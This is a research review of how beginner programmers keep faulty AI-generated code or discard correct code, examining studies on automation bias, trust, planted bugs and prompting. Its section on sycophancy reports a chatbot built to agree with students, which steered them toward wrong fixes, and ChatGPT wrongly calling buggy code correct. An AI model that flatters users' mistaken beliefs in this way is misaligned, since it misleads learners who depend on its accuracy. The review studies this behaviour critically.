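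Running code is only useful if the output can reveal a fault. In one task, learners had to write a program that picks a random number and counts its digits. Codex's version displayed the count but not the number, so a learner who saw "4" could not tell whether it was right. The fix was to add a line displaying the number. Only two of the 11 learners who had copied the task description into the assistant added this line correctly, compared with five of the seven who had written some code themselves before asking. These groups are tiny, and learners who start by writing code may have been better programmers to begin with.

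P14, one of the two who checked properly, submitted the copied fault on another task without running the code. Since the same learner could be careful on one task and not on another, it is risky to sort students into those who check and those who don't.

Several totals in the study do not add up. The pieces that learners ran and those they did not run total 1,490, so the true share of code run could be anywhere from 60% to 71%, depending on how many of the missing 176 were run. The five situations in which learners made requests add up to 1,713 instead of 1,666, perhaps because some requests belonged to two of them. The listed faults cover 283 of the 309 faulty pieces. The study reports that learners rephrased their request after deleting code in "40% (n=130)" of 206 cases, but 130 is 63% of 206. These discrepancies do not change the broad findings, but small counts, such as the 12 removals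 of useful code, deserve less confidence.

The researchers also don't report the decisions learner by learner, so it is unclear how evenly the mistakes were spread. Learners made about 50 requests each on average, and a few children could account for most of the 57 breaks.

### Four ways of working

Kazemitabaar and colleagues sorted the tasks into four approaches, based on how the learner had used Codex. In the single-prompt approach, learners asked for the whole solution at once. In the step-by-step approach, they had Codex write the program in parts. In the hybrid approach, they wrote some parts themselves. In the manual approach, they wrote all the code they submitted, including on 42 tasks where they tried Codex and discarded the result.

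| Way of working | Tasks | Average score for the program | Average score for the later unaided change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 630 | 96% | 62% |
| Step by step | 82 | 76% | 55% |
| Hybrid | 252 | 77% | 73% |
| Manual | 397 | 63% | 73% |

Single prompts produced by far the best programs, but learners then did worse at changing those programs than at changing ones from hybrid or manual work. The researchers say in the preprint's abstract that scores on later changes were lowest after single prompts, but scores were even lower after step-by-step work in their figures.

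At least part of the gap between 62% and 73% could come from the tasks rather than from accepting code without engaging with it, because learners chose how to work and their choices varied with the topic. In the parent experiment, Kazemitabaar and colleagues found that learners used Codex on 48% of the tasks about basics and 84% of those about loops and lists, which came later and were harder. Learners were also especially likely to submit its code unchanged on these later topics. Modifying those programs was harder too, and the assistant group averaged 61% on loops and 50% on lists.

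Learners who had the assistant but wrote the code by hand averaged 63%, compared with 44% for the group without it. The two averages are calculated slightly differently, but the gap also suggests that learners tended to write code themselves when they expected to succeed.

The randomized comparison is better evidence about harm, and it shows none when learners later changed code. The assistant group did slightly better than the other group on those changes. It should have done worse if single prompts, its most common way of working, had badly damaged learners' ability to change code. This doesn't rule out harm to particular learners, especially as use varied widely. Ten of the 33 learners submitted Codex's code unchanged on fewer than four tasks, while 14 did so on more than half.

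The researchers compared each learner's habits with their scores on the two tests after training. Learners who did more hybrid work tended to score higher and those who relied more on single prompts lower, but none of these relationships was statistically significant. In the University of Toronto's *AI code generators could make learning to code easier for young students*, Kazemitabaar recommends encouraging active uses, such as tinkering with the code and checking it by hand. This is sensible, but learners tinkered with generated code in only 30 of the 1,666 cases, too few to show whether tinkering helped them learn.

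## Why students keep wrong code

The function meant to count negative numbers uses `<=` where it needs `<`. Four students might keep it for four different reasons. The first can't follow the code. The second could follow it, but assumes that the assistant got it right and reads the `<=` as the `<` that should be there. The third neither reads the code closely nor runs it on a list with a zero in it. The fourth reads the code, decides that it "adds one for every negative number", and moves on, wrongly believing they have understood it.

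All four students would look the same in a log because each kept wrong code. Their behavior would differ only if the situation changed. A warning that the code may be faulty should help the second student but do little for the first. A failing test would help the third. The fourth may not discover the problem until they have to change the program without help. Most studies have varied only one of these factors, so the evidence for the four causes comes from different experiments on different students.

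### Students who cannot follow the code

*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well beginners read generated code. The 32 participants were Northeastern University students who had finished one introductory Python course and no other computing course. Each did five tasks, 160 in total. In each task, students read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. They then read code that Code Llama had generated for the function and worked out by hand what it would actually return for the same inputs. Half of the tasks had faulty code. The researchers reminded students that the code might contain bugs and that the point was to find them.

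Students succeeded only if they got all three predictions right. They did so for 95 of the descriptions (59%) but only 52 of the pieces of code (32.5%). Even when they had understood the description, they succeeded with the code only 42% of the time, compared with 18% when they had not. They did significantly worse on faulty code than on correct code.

Many students hadn't learned enough Python. Eighteen said the code used features of the language they didn't know, 13 mentioned unfamiliar library functions, and seven had trouble with basic concepts. One student mistook recursion (a standard technique in which a function calls itself) for a mistake in the code and predicted an error for every input. Neither earlier programming experience nor regular use of AI made a detectable difference, though with 32 students the study could only have detected a large one.

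The students never had to decide whether to keep the code, so the 32.5% figure does not measure how often they would have kept wrong code. Sixteen of them reported code that seemed wrong to them even though they couldn't predict its output, and ten of those could say exactly where it departed from the description, which is enough to reject it.

### Students who assume the code is right

One of the five problems, `reverseWords`, asks for a function that spells each word in a list backwards and then sorts the results alphabetically. This is a slightly shortened copy of one of the faulty versions:

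```python
def reverseWords(words):
    words = [w[::-1] for w in words]
    words.sort()
    words = [w[::-1] for w in words]
    return words
```

Suppose the list is "dog", "tea", "cab". The second line uses `[::-1]` to spell each word backwards, which gives "god", "aet", "bac". The third line sorts these into "aet", "bac", "god". The function should return this list, but the fourth line spells every word backwards again, so the function returns "tea", "cab", "dog".

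Students who go wrong here can go wrong in different ways:

| How the student reads the code | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| Follows every line correctly | tea, cab, dog |
| Assumes it does what the description asks | aet, bac, god |
| Thinks `[::-1]` reverses the order of the list | tea, dog, cab |

The third reading is an ordinary tracing error, which produces an answer that matches neither the code nor the description. A student who gives the intended answer probably got it from the description. Zi and colleagues found that 29 of the 32 students at least once gave the same output for the code as for the description when the code returned something else. Only three students said they had assumed that the code worked. The researchers suggest that the cause is automation bias.

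The count is weaker evidence than it looks. Each student made 15 predictions about code, so they had many chances to do this once. They had also just worked out the intended outputs for the same inputs. A student who doesn't know what `[::-1]` means has nothing better to guess from than the description, and can use it without trusting the assistant. Some cases may not involve faulty code, because the count would also include a student who misread the description and gave the same wrong answer twice.

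A rough calculation favors the explanation that students assumed the code was correct. A student who understood the descriptions as often as these students did, but ignored the code and copied their first answers into the second part, would succeed on about 59% of the tasks with correct code and none of those with faulty code, or about 30% overall. The real students scored only slightly higher, at 32.5%, although they didn't all ignore the code, since 19 said they had traced it.

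The results fit a mixture of weak tracing and assumed correctness, but the experiment can't separate the two or establish automation bias. The closest case to automation bias is a student who noticed that the code and the worked example disagreed, and concluded that the example was wrong. Another student had code that failed on all three inputs but predicted an error for only one because it "felt wrong to put error for every single one", which is an expectation about quizzes rather than AI. A better test would give two groups the same faulty code and tell one of them that a classmate had written it.

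It is usually reasonable to assume that generated code is right, and it already was for the learners that Kazemitabaar and colleagues studied in 2022. But students don't report much trust in the code. When *Aware but Unprepared* (2025) asked 61 students whether they trusted generated code to work, 24 said they trusted it somewhat, 24 distrusted it, and none trusted it highly.

### How trust changes with use

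Seeing an AI assistant fail might reduce students' excessive trust in it. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 students in an advanced course at UC San Diego. Most were in their third or fourth year, well past the novice stage, and about half had never used GitHub Copilot. In an 80-minute class, the instructor explained how language models work and demonstrated Copilot, including some of its mistakes. The students then spent ten days using it to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. After each stage, they reported whether their trust had changed.

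| Change in trust | After the class | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 49.3% | 39.4% |
| Stayed the same | 33.8% | 23.9% |
| Fell | 16.9% | 36.6% |

Of the 35 students whose trust rose after the class, 17 gained more trust during the project and 14 lost some. Trust rose after the class for 60% of students new to Copilot and 39% of those who had used it before, but this difference could be due to chance.

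After the class, students whose trust had risen most often mentioned learning about Copilot's features. Nine of the 12 whose trust had fallen mentioned incorrect code. After the project, 57% of students with rising trust cited correct code, while 54% of those with falling trust cited incorrect code. Students could give several reasons, and an equal share of those with falling trust said that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do the parts it can't. Some had repeatedly asked it which file to change and eventually found the file themselves.

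These students were reacting to successes and failures they could see. A missed error looks like a success, so it can't lower a student's trust and may well raise it. Experience should therefore correct trust best among students who are already good at spotting errors. This is consistent with an earlier survey, cited by Shah and colleagues, in which students in a second programming course trusted AI more than students in an advanced one.

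The survey also asked students whether they believed Copilot's output even when unsure that it was correct. On a scale where 3 is neutral, the average answer was 2.42 at the start and 2.55 at the end, not a significant change. The survey measured attitudes, not what students did with the code. UC San Diego's *How Can Computer Science Educators Teach Students to Calibrate Trust* notes that an instructor who demonstrates a tool may seem to endorse it, and reports a plan to repeat the study with 200 students.

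### Students who do not check

Beginners do much better when they know something is wrong. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in a first C course at the University of Auckland. Whenever the assistant produced a correct program, the researchers' system tried to add a small fault before the student saw it. In one exercise, the altered program counted every negative number twice. The researchers warned the students to expect mistakes, and when a hidden test failed, the system showed them the failing case. When the first code a student received had a planted fault, their first response solved the problem about 90% of the time.

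This is far from the 32.5% in Zi and colleagues' experiment, although the two figures measure different things. The Auckland students could run the code as often as they liked, had a week to finish, and could ask the assistant for a new version instead of finding the fault. Still, 92% of those who chose to edit the code themselves succeeded, typically by changing about four characters. Many beginners can evidently fix a small fault once they have seen the code fail, but in ordinary work they have to produce that failure themselves.

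Students often leave it to the marking system to find out whether generated code is right. Rahe and Maalej chose an exercise that ChatGPT could not solve directly, in which students had to make a program crash with a particular error. When students received generated code between two submissions, the later submission was closer to that code than to the earlier submission in 62% of cases. Students without the chatbot tended to improve their own solution bit by bit. Submitting code is a kind of check, but students mostly learn from it that the code is wrong, not why.

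Some students do check the code but learn nothing from checking it. In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students in a first C++ course at a small American university write one program with the Copilot and ChatGPT of the time. The program had to read numbers until the user typed zero, then report whether more of them were positive or negative. Students had 35 minutes and thought aloud while a device tracked their eyes. Their professor had used both tools in class all term and often discussed the tools' mistakes.

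Copilot suggested five numbered variables to one student, P21, who accepted them and then deleted the fifth because the sample input had four numbers. P21 wrote a program that could read only four numbers. Because it was built around the sample cases, it worked on them and the fault didn't show. P21 said "Hope we're good" and submitted the program, which passed 1 of 25 tests.

Students can also check code by reading it, but this is harder than running it and takes beginners a great deal of effort. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) points out that programmers can't run an incomplete fragment of code, and that they tend to skim generated code when they should follow it step by step. Earlier experiments cited by O'Brien and colleagues found that people rely more on an AI when checking its output takes more effort.

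### Students who believe they have understood

Another student in the C++ study, P7, had earlier described using ChatGPT as a personal tutor. P7 asked it for instructions "but not the full answer", and the reply contained six steps followed by a complete program. P7 read only the first step, then scrolled down to the code and copied it, saying this would help them understand it. They couldn't follow its loop and asked the researcher, "How does a loop stop?" After several more requests, P7's program passed every test.

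The eye tracker recorded something similar with P17, who kept looking back and forth between ChatGPT's program and their own. P17 was putting the pieces in the wrong places, though the glances could pass for careful comparison. For instance, while writing the inside of the loop, they were looking at the part of ChatGPT's program that chose the final message. P17 then deleted everything and pasted in ChatGPT's version. Afterwards they said that Copilot just fills in what you would have typed anyway.

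Prather and colleagues call this an "illusion of competence". In an earlier study with the same problem and no AI, 11 of 31 students ran out of time and knew they had failed. With AI, ten of the 21 students struggled, but nine of them finished. The researchers believe that most of the nine would not have finished without AI, and that most of the ten came away thinking they understood more than they did.

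This is a reasonable reading of the sessions, but the researchers didn't test anyone's understanding afterwards. Not every struggling student had the illusion. P17 also said, "I really don't understand code at all", and another student called themselves a failure for turning to ChatGPT too soon.

The acceptance rates are less persuasive than the observations. The paper reports that struggling students accepted 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions on average and the others 24.5%. Those averages match the individual figures only if P1 is counted among the students without difficulties, but P1 had five recorded difficulties and was the only student who didn't finish. Moving P1 to the struggling group changes the averages to 32.5% and 25.1%, a gap that could be chance in groups this small. Acceptance rates also don't distinguish good suggestions from bad ones. P19 accepted 33%, close to the struggling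 students' average, but read each long suggestion, compared it with the problem and finished in five minutes.

Other studies have measured understanding more directly. *The Vibe-Check Protocol* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Rojas-Galeano in which students felt fairly confident while working with AI, but many later struggled to make simple additions to the same code on their own. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar program, first without Copilot and then with it. With Copilot they worked faster and passed more tests, but they scored no better on questions about how the program worked, even though they had already spent half an hour on the program. After writing, students who understood more went back to look at the code 4.7 times as often as those who understood less. Looking back may have helped them understand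 the code, or they may have done it because they were better programmers.

### When the chatbot agrees with a mistake

A chatbot can also confirm a student's false belief. One of the C++ students pasted in a program that still counted wrongly, and ChatGPT's reply began, "Your updated code looks correct." Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user.

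Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested how a chatbot's agreement affected 24 undergraduates with basic but not expert knowledge of machine learning. Each student tried to improve two programs that trained a model to sort data into two groups, such as people with high and low incomes. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. Students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then worked for 10 to 15 minutes with a chatbot. They used a different version for each program, and the versions differed in how much they agreed with students, not in how much they praised them. One had instructions to support the student's beliefs, while the other had no such instructions and tended to correct them.

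For example, one model was overfitting, meaning it had learned its training data too closely to do well on new data. If a student thought it had the opposite problem and asked how to solve that, the agreeable chatbot would tend to help them make the wrong change, while the other chatbot would tend to point out the mistake.

The researchers scored each program on a scale from 0% (the original program) to 100% (all four errors fixed). Students improved their programs by an average of 49.3% with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeable one, a gain not reliably above zero. They brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often, and followed both at similar rates. But over-reliance took up 47% of their work with the agreeable chatbot and 3% with the corrective one. One student who spent several exchanges trying to get irrelevant code to run later explained, "when I don't know,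 I just follow the chatbot".

Only seven students described a difference between the chatbots that related to agreement. Twelve saw no difference, and five noticed only things like formatting or depth of explanation. Some students who noticed a difference blamed their own questions for it. Students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but thought the corrective one offered more alternative ideas and led to better results.

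The gap between 49.3% and 4.8% is probably larger than it would be in practice. A separate AI model had used the solutions to identify each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots, so the corrective chatbot had information an ordinary one would lack. The agreeable chatbot also gave worse advice. On a set of questions containing misconceptions, an AI judge found the corrective chatbot more accurate 68% of the time and the agreeable one 23%. The experiment therefore can't separate the harm caused by agreement from the harm caused by bad advice.

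### When it makes sense not to read

Keeping code without reading it can be sensible. Beginners are poor at predicting what code does by reading it, but they can run it and see the output at once. If the tests are good, a student in a hurry may gain little from reading the code.

Suppose that 190 of 1,000 generated programs are faulty, about the share in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study, and that tests catch 90% of the faulty ones. Of the 829 programs that pass, 19 are faulty, or about 2%. Student A in the earlier example rejected a third of flawed code and an eighth of sound code. At those rates, a student who read all 829 programs would catch about 6 of the 19 faulty ones and reject about 101 sound ones. This review is worthwhile only if a missed fault does at least 16 times as much harm as a needless deletion.

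If the tests catch only half of the faults, 95 of the 905 programs that pass are faulty. Reading the code would then catch about 32 of them but still wrongly reject 101 good programs, so it would be worthwhile if missing a fault were a little over three times as bad as rejecting a good program. Both calculations probably overstate how many faults reading would catch, because faults that tests miss are likely to be hard to see as well.

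But the argument depends on the quality of the tests, which students often can't judge. P21's sample cases looked like good evidence until 24 other tests failed. The argument also considers only the code. A student who keeps a correct program without reading it misses the practice that the exercise was meant to provide.

Lack of time is a weaker excuse for keeping wrong code in a long project than in a single exercise. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes students who added code to shared projects because it seemed to work, and found the errors only later, when they took more work to fix. Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, followed 43 senior students through a semester-long team project at the University of Victoria. Under deadlines they couldn't control, some relied on AI until they were stuck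 with code they had produced but couldn't understand, and then needed AI even more to continue. When deadlines were looser, some of them used the time to learn what they were missing and began making their own decisions again.

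## Why students delete or refuse useful code

Deleting useful code is harder to study than keeping wrong code because it leaves no fault in the finished program. Suppose the assistant writes a correct function for counting negative numbers, but a student deletes it and spends ten minutes writing another that also works. The submission passes every test, and the teacher can't tell that the student lost ten minutes.

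A session log shows deletions, but someone still has to judge whether the deleted code was correct. Kazemitabaar and colleagues checked code by hand and still reported few usable counts, such as the 12 times learners removed useful code they hadn't asked for. Researchers can also give students advice they know to be right or wrong and record what the students refuse. This gives clear error rates, but for an artificial task.

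### First encounters with Copilot

*It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2023) describes 19 students who used GitHub Copilot for the first time in April 2022. They were in the last week of a first C++ course and had 30 minutes to write a program, based on Minesweeper, that reads a grid of mines and empty squares and replaces each empty square with the number of mines next to it. A researcher sat with each student, took notes and asked questions afterwards. Some of the same researchers later ran the eye-tracking study with P7 and P17.

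Thirteen of the 19 students deleted code they had just accepted, without first changing any of it. Prather and colleagues think students were accepting suggestions without reading them carefully. The researchers don't say whether the deleted code was right, so some deletions may have been justified. But the students' comments suggest they often had reasons other than errors in the code. One accepted a suggestion by accident and was visibly annoyed. Several complained that Copilot offered too much code at once, and students changed or deleted long suggestions more often than short ones. Some of the deleted code may have been good but too long for a beginner to take in.

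In a pattern the researchers call "shepherding", students spend most of their time trying to get the tool to produce the code they think they need. Participant 4, for example, typed out a loop that Copilot had suggested, character by character, instead of pressing Tab to accept it. The student then pressed Tab to accept the loop's contents, but later typed out the next loop by hand too. The researchers suggest that novices may be uneasy about accepting a lot of code they didn't write.

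In "drifting", students hesitantly accept a suggestion, perhaps try changing it, delete it, and repeat the process with the next one. The closest example is participant 13, who puzzled over several suggestions and accepted many of them, including some that could not have helped, but never adapted any. The student said of Copilot, "It messes up my thought process." The paper doesn't mention participant 13 deleting any suggestions, so the example shows the lack of direction more clearly than the full cycle.

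Both patterns can include typing out, changing and deleting suggestions. They differ in whether the student has a plan, which an observer has to guess. A drifting student may delete good code without ever deciding that it is bad. Copilot's constant suggestions probably encouraged drifting. It may be less common with chat assistants, which wait for a question.

### When a correct change seems to fail

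Students were discarding good work before AI assistants existed. In *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students' Debugging Behaviour in Python*, Gale and Sentance (2025) gave 73 English pupils, aged about 12 to 14, five short programs containing errors. The pupils knew how many errors each program had, but nobody told them when they had fixed one. The researchers logged the code each time a pupil ran it, for a total of 7,210 runs.

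At some point, 33 of the 73 pupils undid a correct fix. One of the exercises shows how this can happen. The program should print the first 12 multiples of 6, and includes these two lines:

```python
count = "1"
while count < 12:
```

The quotation marks make `count` text, which Python can't compare with a number, so the program stops with an error message about the `while` line. That line is also wrong, because the loop would stop after 11 multiples. If a pupil correctly changes `<` to `<=`, the program still stops at the same line because of the quotation marks. The pupil may conclude that the change was wrong and undo it.

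Gale and Sentance found that 53 pupils fixed a logical error while something else kept the program from running, so they couldn't see that the fix had worked. Some seemed to expect the fix to remove the error message, and undid it when the message stayed. More pupils added a logical error (59) than fixed an original one (56).

An earlier study of younger pupils, *Understanding Problem Solving Behavior of 6-8 Graders in a Debugging Game* (2017), logged how pupils repaired programs in a game. According to Gale and Sentance, its 22 pupils also undid correct changes, and some deleted large amounts of code at once. The study attributed this to pupils changing the program before they understood it.

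None of these pupils had an AI assistant, but like students using generated code, they were working on code someone else had written. If a student pastes a correct function into a program with a fault elsewhere, the program will still fail, and the new function is the obvious thing to blame. No one seems to have measured how often this happens.

### How often students refuse sound advice

In a 2025 experiment, Pitts and colleagues gave 50 students 14 Python problems, each with sound or flawed advice from a chatbot. Before starting, students rated themselves on six scales, including programming literacy (knowledge of programming concepts and ability to read code), confidence in their programming, and need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking).

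Students who rated their programming literacy higher refused less of the sound advice (a correlation of −0.439). Confidence and need for cognition had weaker correlations in the same direction. None of the six scales predicted how much flawed advice a student followed. Students who followed more flawed advice reported afterwards that they trusted the chatbot more and were more satisfied with it (a correlation of 0.348), and they were more likely to admit that they had relied on it too readily (0.355).

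The researchers called this a pilot, and the results are uncertain. They compared ten scales with three measures of reliance, and 12 of the 30 correlations were significant at the usual threshold, where one or two would be by chance alone. If the threshold is tightened to account for 30 tests, only two remain significant, the one between literacy and under-reliance and the one between trust and over-reliance. With 50 students, the true correlation for literacy could still plausibly be anywhere from about −0.18 to −0.64.

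The difference between the two errors could also be partly due to the small sample. With 50 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the experiment would usually have missed a modest link between literacy and over-reliance.

If the difference is real, signal detection theory offers one explanation. Better programmers should be better at telling sound advice from flawed advice, which would make them less likely to refuse the sound or accept the flawed. If they are also more willing to accept advice in general, perhaps because they can follow the chatbot's reasoning, they would refuse sound advice even less often but lose some or all of their advantage in catching flawed advice.

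*Trust and Reliance on AI in Education* (Pitts, Rani and Mildort, 2026), a much larger follow-up to the pilot, reports average error rates, whereas the pilot paper gives only correlations. In the follow-up, 432 students at the University of Florida predicted the output of 14 short pieces of Python, again with eight sound and six flawed recommendations. On average, they followed 86.03% of the flawed advice and refused only 2.37% of the sound advice, which is about 2,230 cases of over-reliance and 82 of under-reliance. Since there were only about 82 refusals of sound advice, at least four in five students refused none of it.

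These students made the right choice 61.77% of the time. Someone who followed every recommendation without reading it would have scored 57%.

Applying the earlier formulas to the average rates gives a sensitivity of about 0.90 and a bias of about 1.53, compared with 0.72 and 0.79 for student A. The Florida students therefore had some ability to spot bad advice, but they accepted advice so readily that they seldom used that ability. The comparison is rough because students varied a lot and averaging their rates distorts both figures.

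The follow-up also found no sign that better programmers chose more wisely overall:

| Self-rating before the task | Correlation with appropriate reliance, 50 students | Correlation with appropriate reliance, 432 students |
|---|---|---|
| Programming literacy | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Confidence in programming | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Need for cognition | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The larger study doesn't directly test the pilot's finding about refusals, because the paper doesn't report correlations for under-reliance separately. There were also too few refusals for such correlations to show much. But because refusals were so rare, almost all the variation in appropriate reliance must have come from how students responded to flawed advice. The study therefore supports the pilot's other finding, that self-rated programming skill doesn't predict over-reliance.

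Pitts and colleagues found that students with the least trust tended to choose best, and that appropriate reliance fell as trust rose. They had tested whether students with moderate trust did best, since distrustful students might refuse good advice. Distrust did little harm in this experiment, where 43% of the advice was wrong and hardly anyone refused the rest. It could do more harm with an assistant that is nearly always right.

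The 2.37% also depends on how the researchers scored refusals. They counted students who ignored the chatbot but reached the same answer as accepting its advice, and students who tried to follow the advice but made a mistake as refusing it. The figure is therefore the share of problems that students got wrong despite sound advice. Students may have ignored good advice more often than that and still answered correctly.

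Students in ordinary classes can be much less willing to follow AI advice. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) analyzed 315 conversations between university students and ChatGPT about quiz questions in mathematics, science and economics. ChatGPT's advice was correct and relevant in 212 of them. Students didn't follow it in 81 of those cases (38%), and then got the answer right 35 times and wrong 46 times.

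The setting probably explains part of the gap. In autumn 2023, most of the students had little experience with ChatGPT, which had just replaced the peers who had led their study sessions for eight weeks. Students also asked their own questions, so ChatGPT often replied with a hint or a formula rather than an answer they could copy.

Ignoring correct advice did students surprisingly little harm. They got 43% of their answers right, compared with 50% for students who followed it, and the difference could easily be chance. They may have ignored it mostly on questions they could already answer. Many students who followed the advice also couldn't apply it correctly. One got the correct formula for entropy from ChatGPT but divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently forgetting to convert the temperature from Celsius. The line between following and ignoring advice is blurry, because Zheng and colleagues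 classify this example as following the advice and failing, but write in their explanation that the student did not follow it. Another language model did most of the classification, and its labels matched those of human judges a little over 85% of the time.

### Whether expertise reduces refusals

The Florida pilot suggests that people who know more refuse good advice less often, but a study of tutors seems to show the opposite. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise is specific about what the student did well and credits effort, so "good job" doesn't qualify. After a short training module, everyone judged 100 examples, 20 without help and 80 with a verdict from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

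The paper reports that tutors went wrong on 19.5% of the examples that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 13.1% for lay people. When the AI was wrong, tutors made the same mistake 66.0% of the time and lay people 74.4%. These averages include the examples where participants saw no AI verdict, which blurs the comparison. Leaving those out gives a clearer picture:

| | Trained tutors | Lay people |
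|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Under-reliance when they saw the AI's verdict | 18% | 11% |
| Over-reliance when they saw the AI's verdict | 70% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Bias | 0.71 | 1.03 |

The last two rows, which Chen and colleagues did not calculate, suggest that tutors and lay people were equally good at telling the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones. Tutors were less willing to accept a verdict, which lowered their accuracy because the AI was usually right. With its help, tutors scored between 70% and 73%, while lay people scored between 74% and 77%. Both groups would have scored higher if they had always agreed with the AI.

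The tutors were experts by training but did no better than lay people at this task, so the study is weak evidence about how real skill affects refusals. It does show that people can refuse more advice without being better at judging it, and a likely reason is that the tutors felt qualified to disagree. But confidence can't be the full explanation, because the more confident students in the Florida pilot refused good advice less often. Those students may have known more, since confidence and programming literacy tend to go together (their correlation in the larger Florida study was 0.68).

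Written explanations from the AI also made tutors more likely to accept its verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. When tutors saw only a verdict, they rejected 20.6% of the correct ones and followed 66.0% of the wrong ones. When they also saw an explanation, they rejected 15.6% of the correct ones and followed 75.0% of the wrong ones.

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes a pattern in which people new to AI tend to reject it outright, those with moderate knowledge judge it best, and heavy users may trust it too much. The Florida results give this pattern little support. Hardly any of the 432 students rejected sound advice, and their self-rated knowledge of AI barely correlated with how well they chose (0.03). However, few of them were likely to be complete newcomers to AI.

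The best guess is that beginners with more programming skill are less likely to mistakenly refuse correct code they requested from an assistant, because they have to understand the code to recognize that it is correct. This guess rests mainly on one correlation among 50 students. None of these studies compared novices with skilled programmers as both groups deleted real code.

### Refusals that make sense

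A student can have good reasons to refuse code that works. The simplest is time. Suppose it takes *w* minutes to write a function and *r* minutes to read a suggested one carefully, and the suggestion is right with probability *p*. A student who reads it first spends *r* minutes, plus another *w* if it turns out to be wrong. This is quicker than writing the function straight away only if:

r < p × w

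Prather and colleagues cite studies that put the model behind Copilot at 70% to 80% correct on beginners' exercises. At 75%, a student who could write a function in eight minutes would save time on average only if reading the suggestion took less than six. At 95%, the limit rises to 7.6 minutes. A more accurate assistant therefore gives students less reason to refuse suggestions, but refusing still saves time for a student who would take longer to read a long suggestion than to write a short program. One student in the Copilot study complained of having "Wasted time reading instead of thinking".

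Students may also refuse code because they want the practice. Another student in that study thought that typing code yourself "helps you memorize little things and details", such as where the semicolons go. This could also explain why some students type out Copilot's suggestions by hand. Others worried that using generated code would make them stop paying attention in class or become worse at solving problems. Students who act on these worries may learn more from the course, even though they spend a little longer on the exercise.

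Some students have little to refuse because they don't ask the AI for help. Adeeb and Muldner (2025) taught 21 novices the basics of programming, then had them use ChatGPT to learn about loops and work out what four programs would output. According to the abstract in Third Bit's *papers 2026 08* (2026), the novices solved far more of the problems independently than the researchers had expected from earlier reports of over-reliance. Because the exercise was meant to help them learn, this shouldn't be counted as under-reliance.

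Course rules can give students a reason to delete code even when it works. If a course bans AI, keeping correct AI-generated code may be misconduct. Under the Hamburg rules, students who can't explain a correct function are better off deleting it and writing one they understand. Outside the classroom, programmers may have to refuse good code for legal reasons. Copilot sometimes reproduced long passages from published programs without naming the source, and the licenses on those programs can restrict how others use the code.

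Authorship is harder to settle. According to a review cited by Prather and colleagues, students sometimes justify plagiarism by saying they put effort into adapting someone else's code. Students could say the same about almost any suggestion they edit. The researchers leave open how much generated code a program can contain before a student can no longer claim to have written it. They also ask whether students who type out a suggestion character by character, as participant 4 did, have written the program. A student who submits work under their own name, and is unsure whether it counts as theirs, has a sensible reason to delete a suggestion even if it is correct.

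## Editing the code or asking the assistant again

When generated code fails a test, a student usually either edits it by hand or re-prompts the assistant. Editing and re-prompting require different knowledge. To edit the function that counts negative numbers, the student has to find the faulty line and know that `<=` includes zero and `<` does not. A student who re-prompts can ignore the code but has to work out what the function should have done and describe it, for example by writing "zero is not negative". *Commenting with Copilot* (2026) summarizes earlier research which found that beginners often struggle to decide how to change a failed prompt.

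Pădurean, Gotovos and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaving Natural Language Prompting with Code Editing for Solving Programming Tasks*, reproduce a session in which a student tried both. The exercise was to write a function called `process_list` that sorts part of a list. The assistant's first version had the wrong name, so the tests couldn't find it, and the student corrected the name by hand. The function still failed, because it sorted the list but never returned it. The student then re-prompted with a longer description of the sorting, which had been right all along, and got code equivalent to this:

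```python
def process_list(numbers, first, last):
    part = sorted(numbers[first:last + 1])
    numbers[first:last + 1] = part
```

The new code does the same thing as the old version in one more line, and it fails for the same reason, which is that it doesn't return the list. The new prompt didn't help because it didn't mention this. The student went back to editing and passed on the third try, after adding a last line that returns the list. A student who knows to ask for that line already more or less knows how to fix the code.

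### What a new prompt has to add

Students might fail at prompting because they lack the technical vocabulary or because they leave out information. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared these explanations using 1,749 prompts from early 2023, written by 80 students who had each taken one programming course. The students saw a few examples of a function's inputs and outputs, then described the function in words so that an AI model could write it. If the code failed, they could only rewrite the description or give up.

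One function had to add up a grocery bill with sales tax. A student described the arithmetic correctly, but the code failed because the expected answers had two decimal places. The student added a sentence about rounding, and the next version passed.

The researchers listed the facts that each function's description needed, such as the rounding. When a student's last prompt contained all of them, the code passed 86% of the time. When at least one was missing, it passed 40% of the time, and some of those prompts had stated the answers to the visible tests. Vocabulary mattered much less, and replacing students' informal words with standard terms did not reliably fix prompts that had failed.

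*Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (Pădurean, Blake and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps with a newer model, GPT-4o mini. More than 900 students in a C course solved exercises using only prompts. In one exercise, on sorting part of an array (C's version of a list), 93% of the failed first prompts the researchers examined did not properly explain what the function should do.

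But not every gap mattered. The researchers counted missing names for the function's inputs as mistakes, although the tests didn't require particular names. The number of mistakes in a first prompt also had little or no correlation with how many more messages the student needed (all correlations were below 0.2). Because the researchers examined only failed prompts, we don't know how many successful ones had the same gaps.

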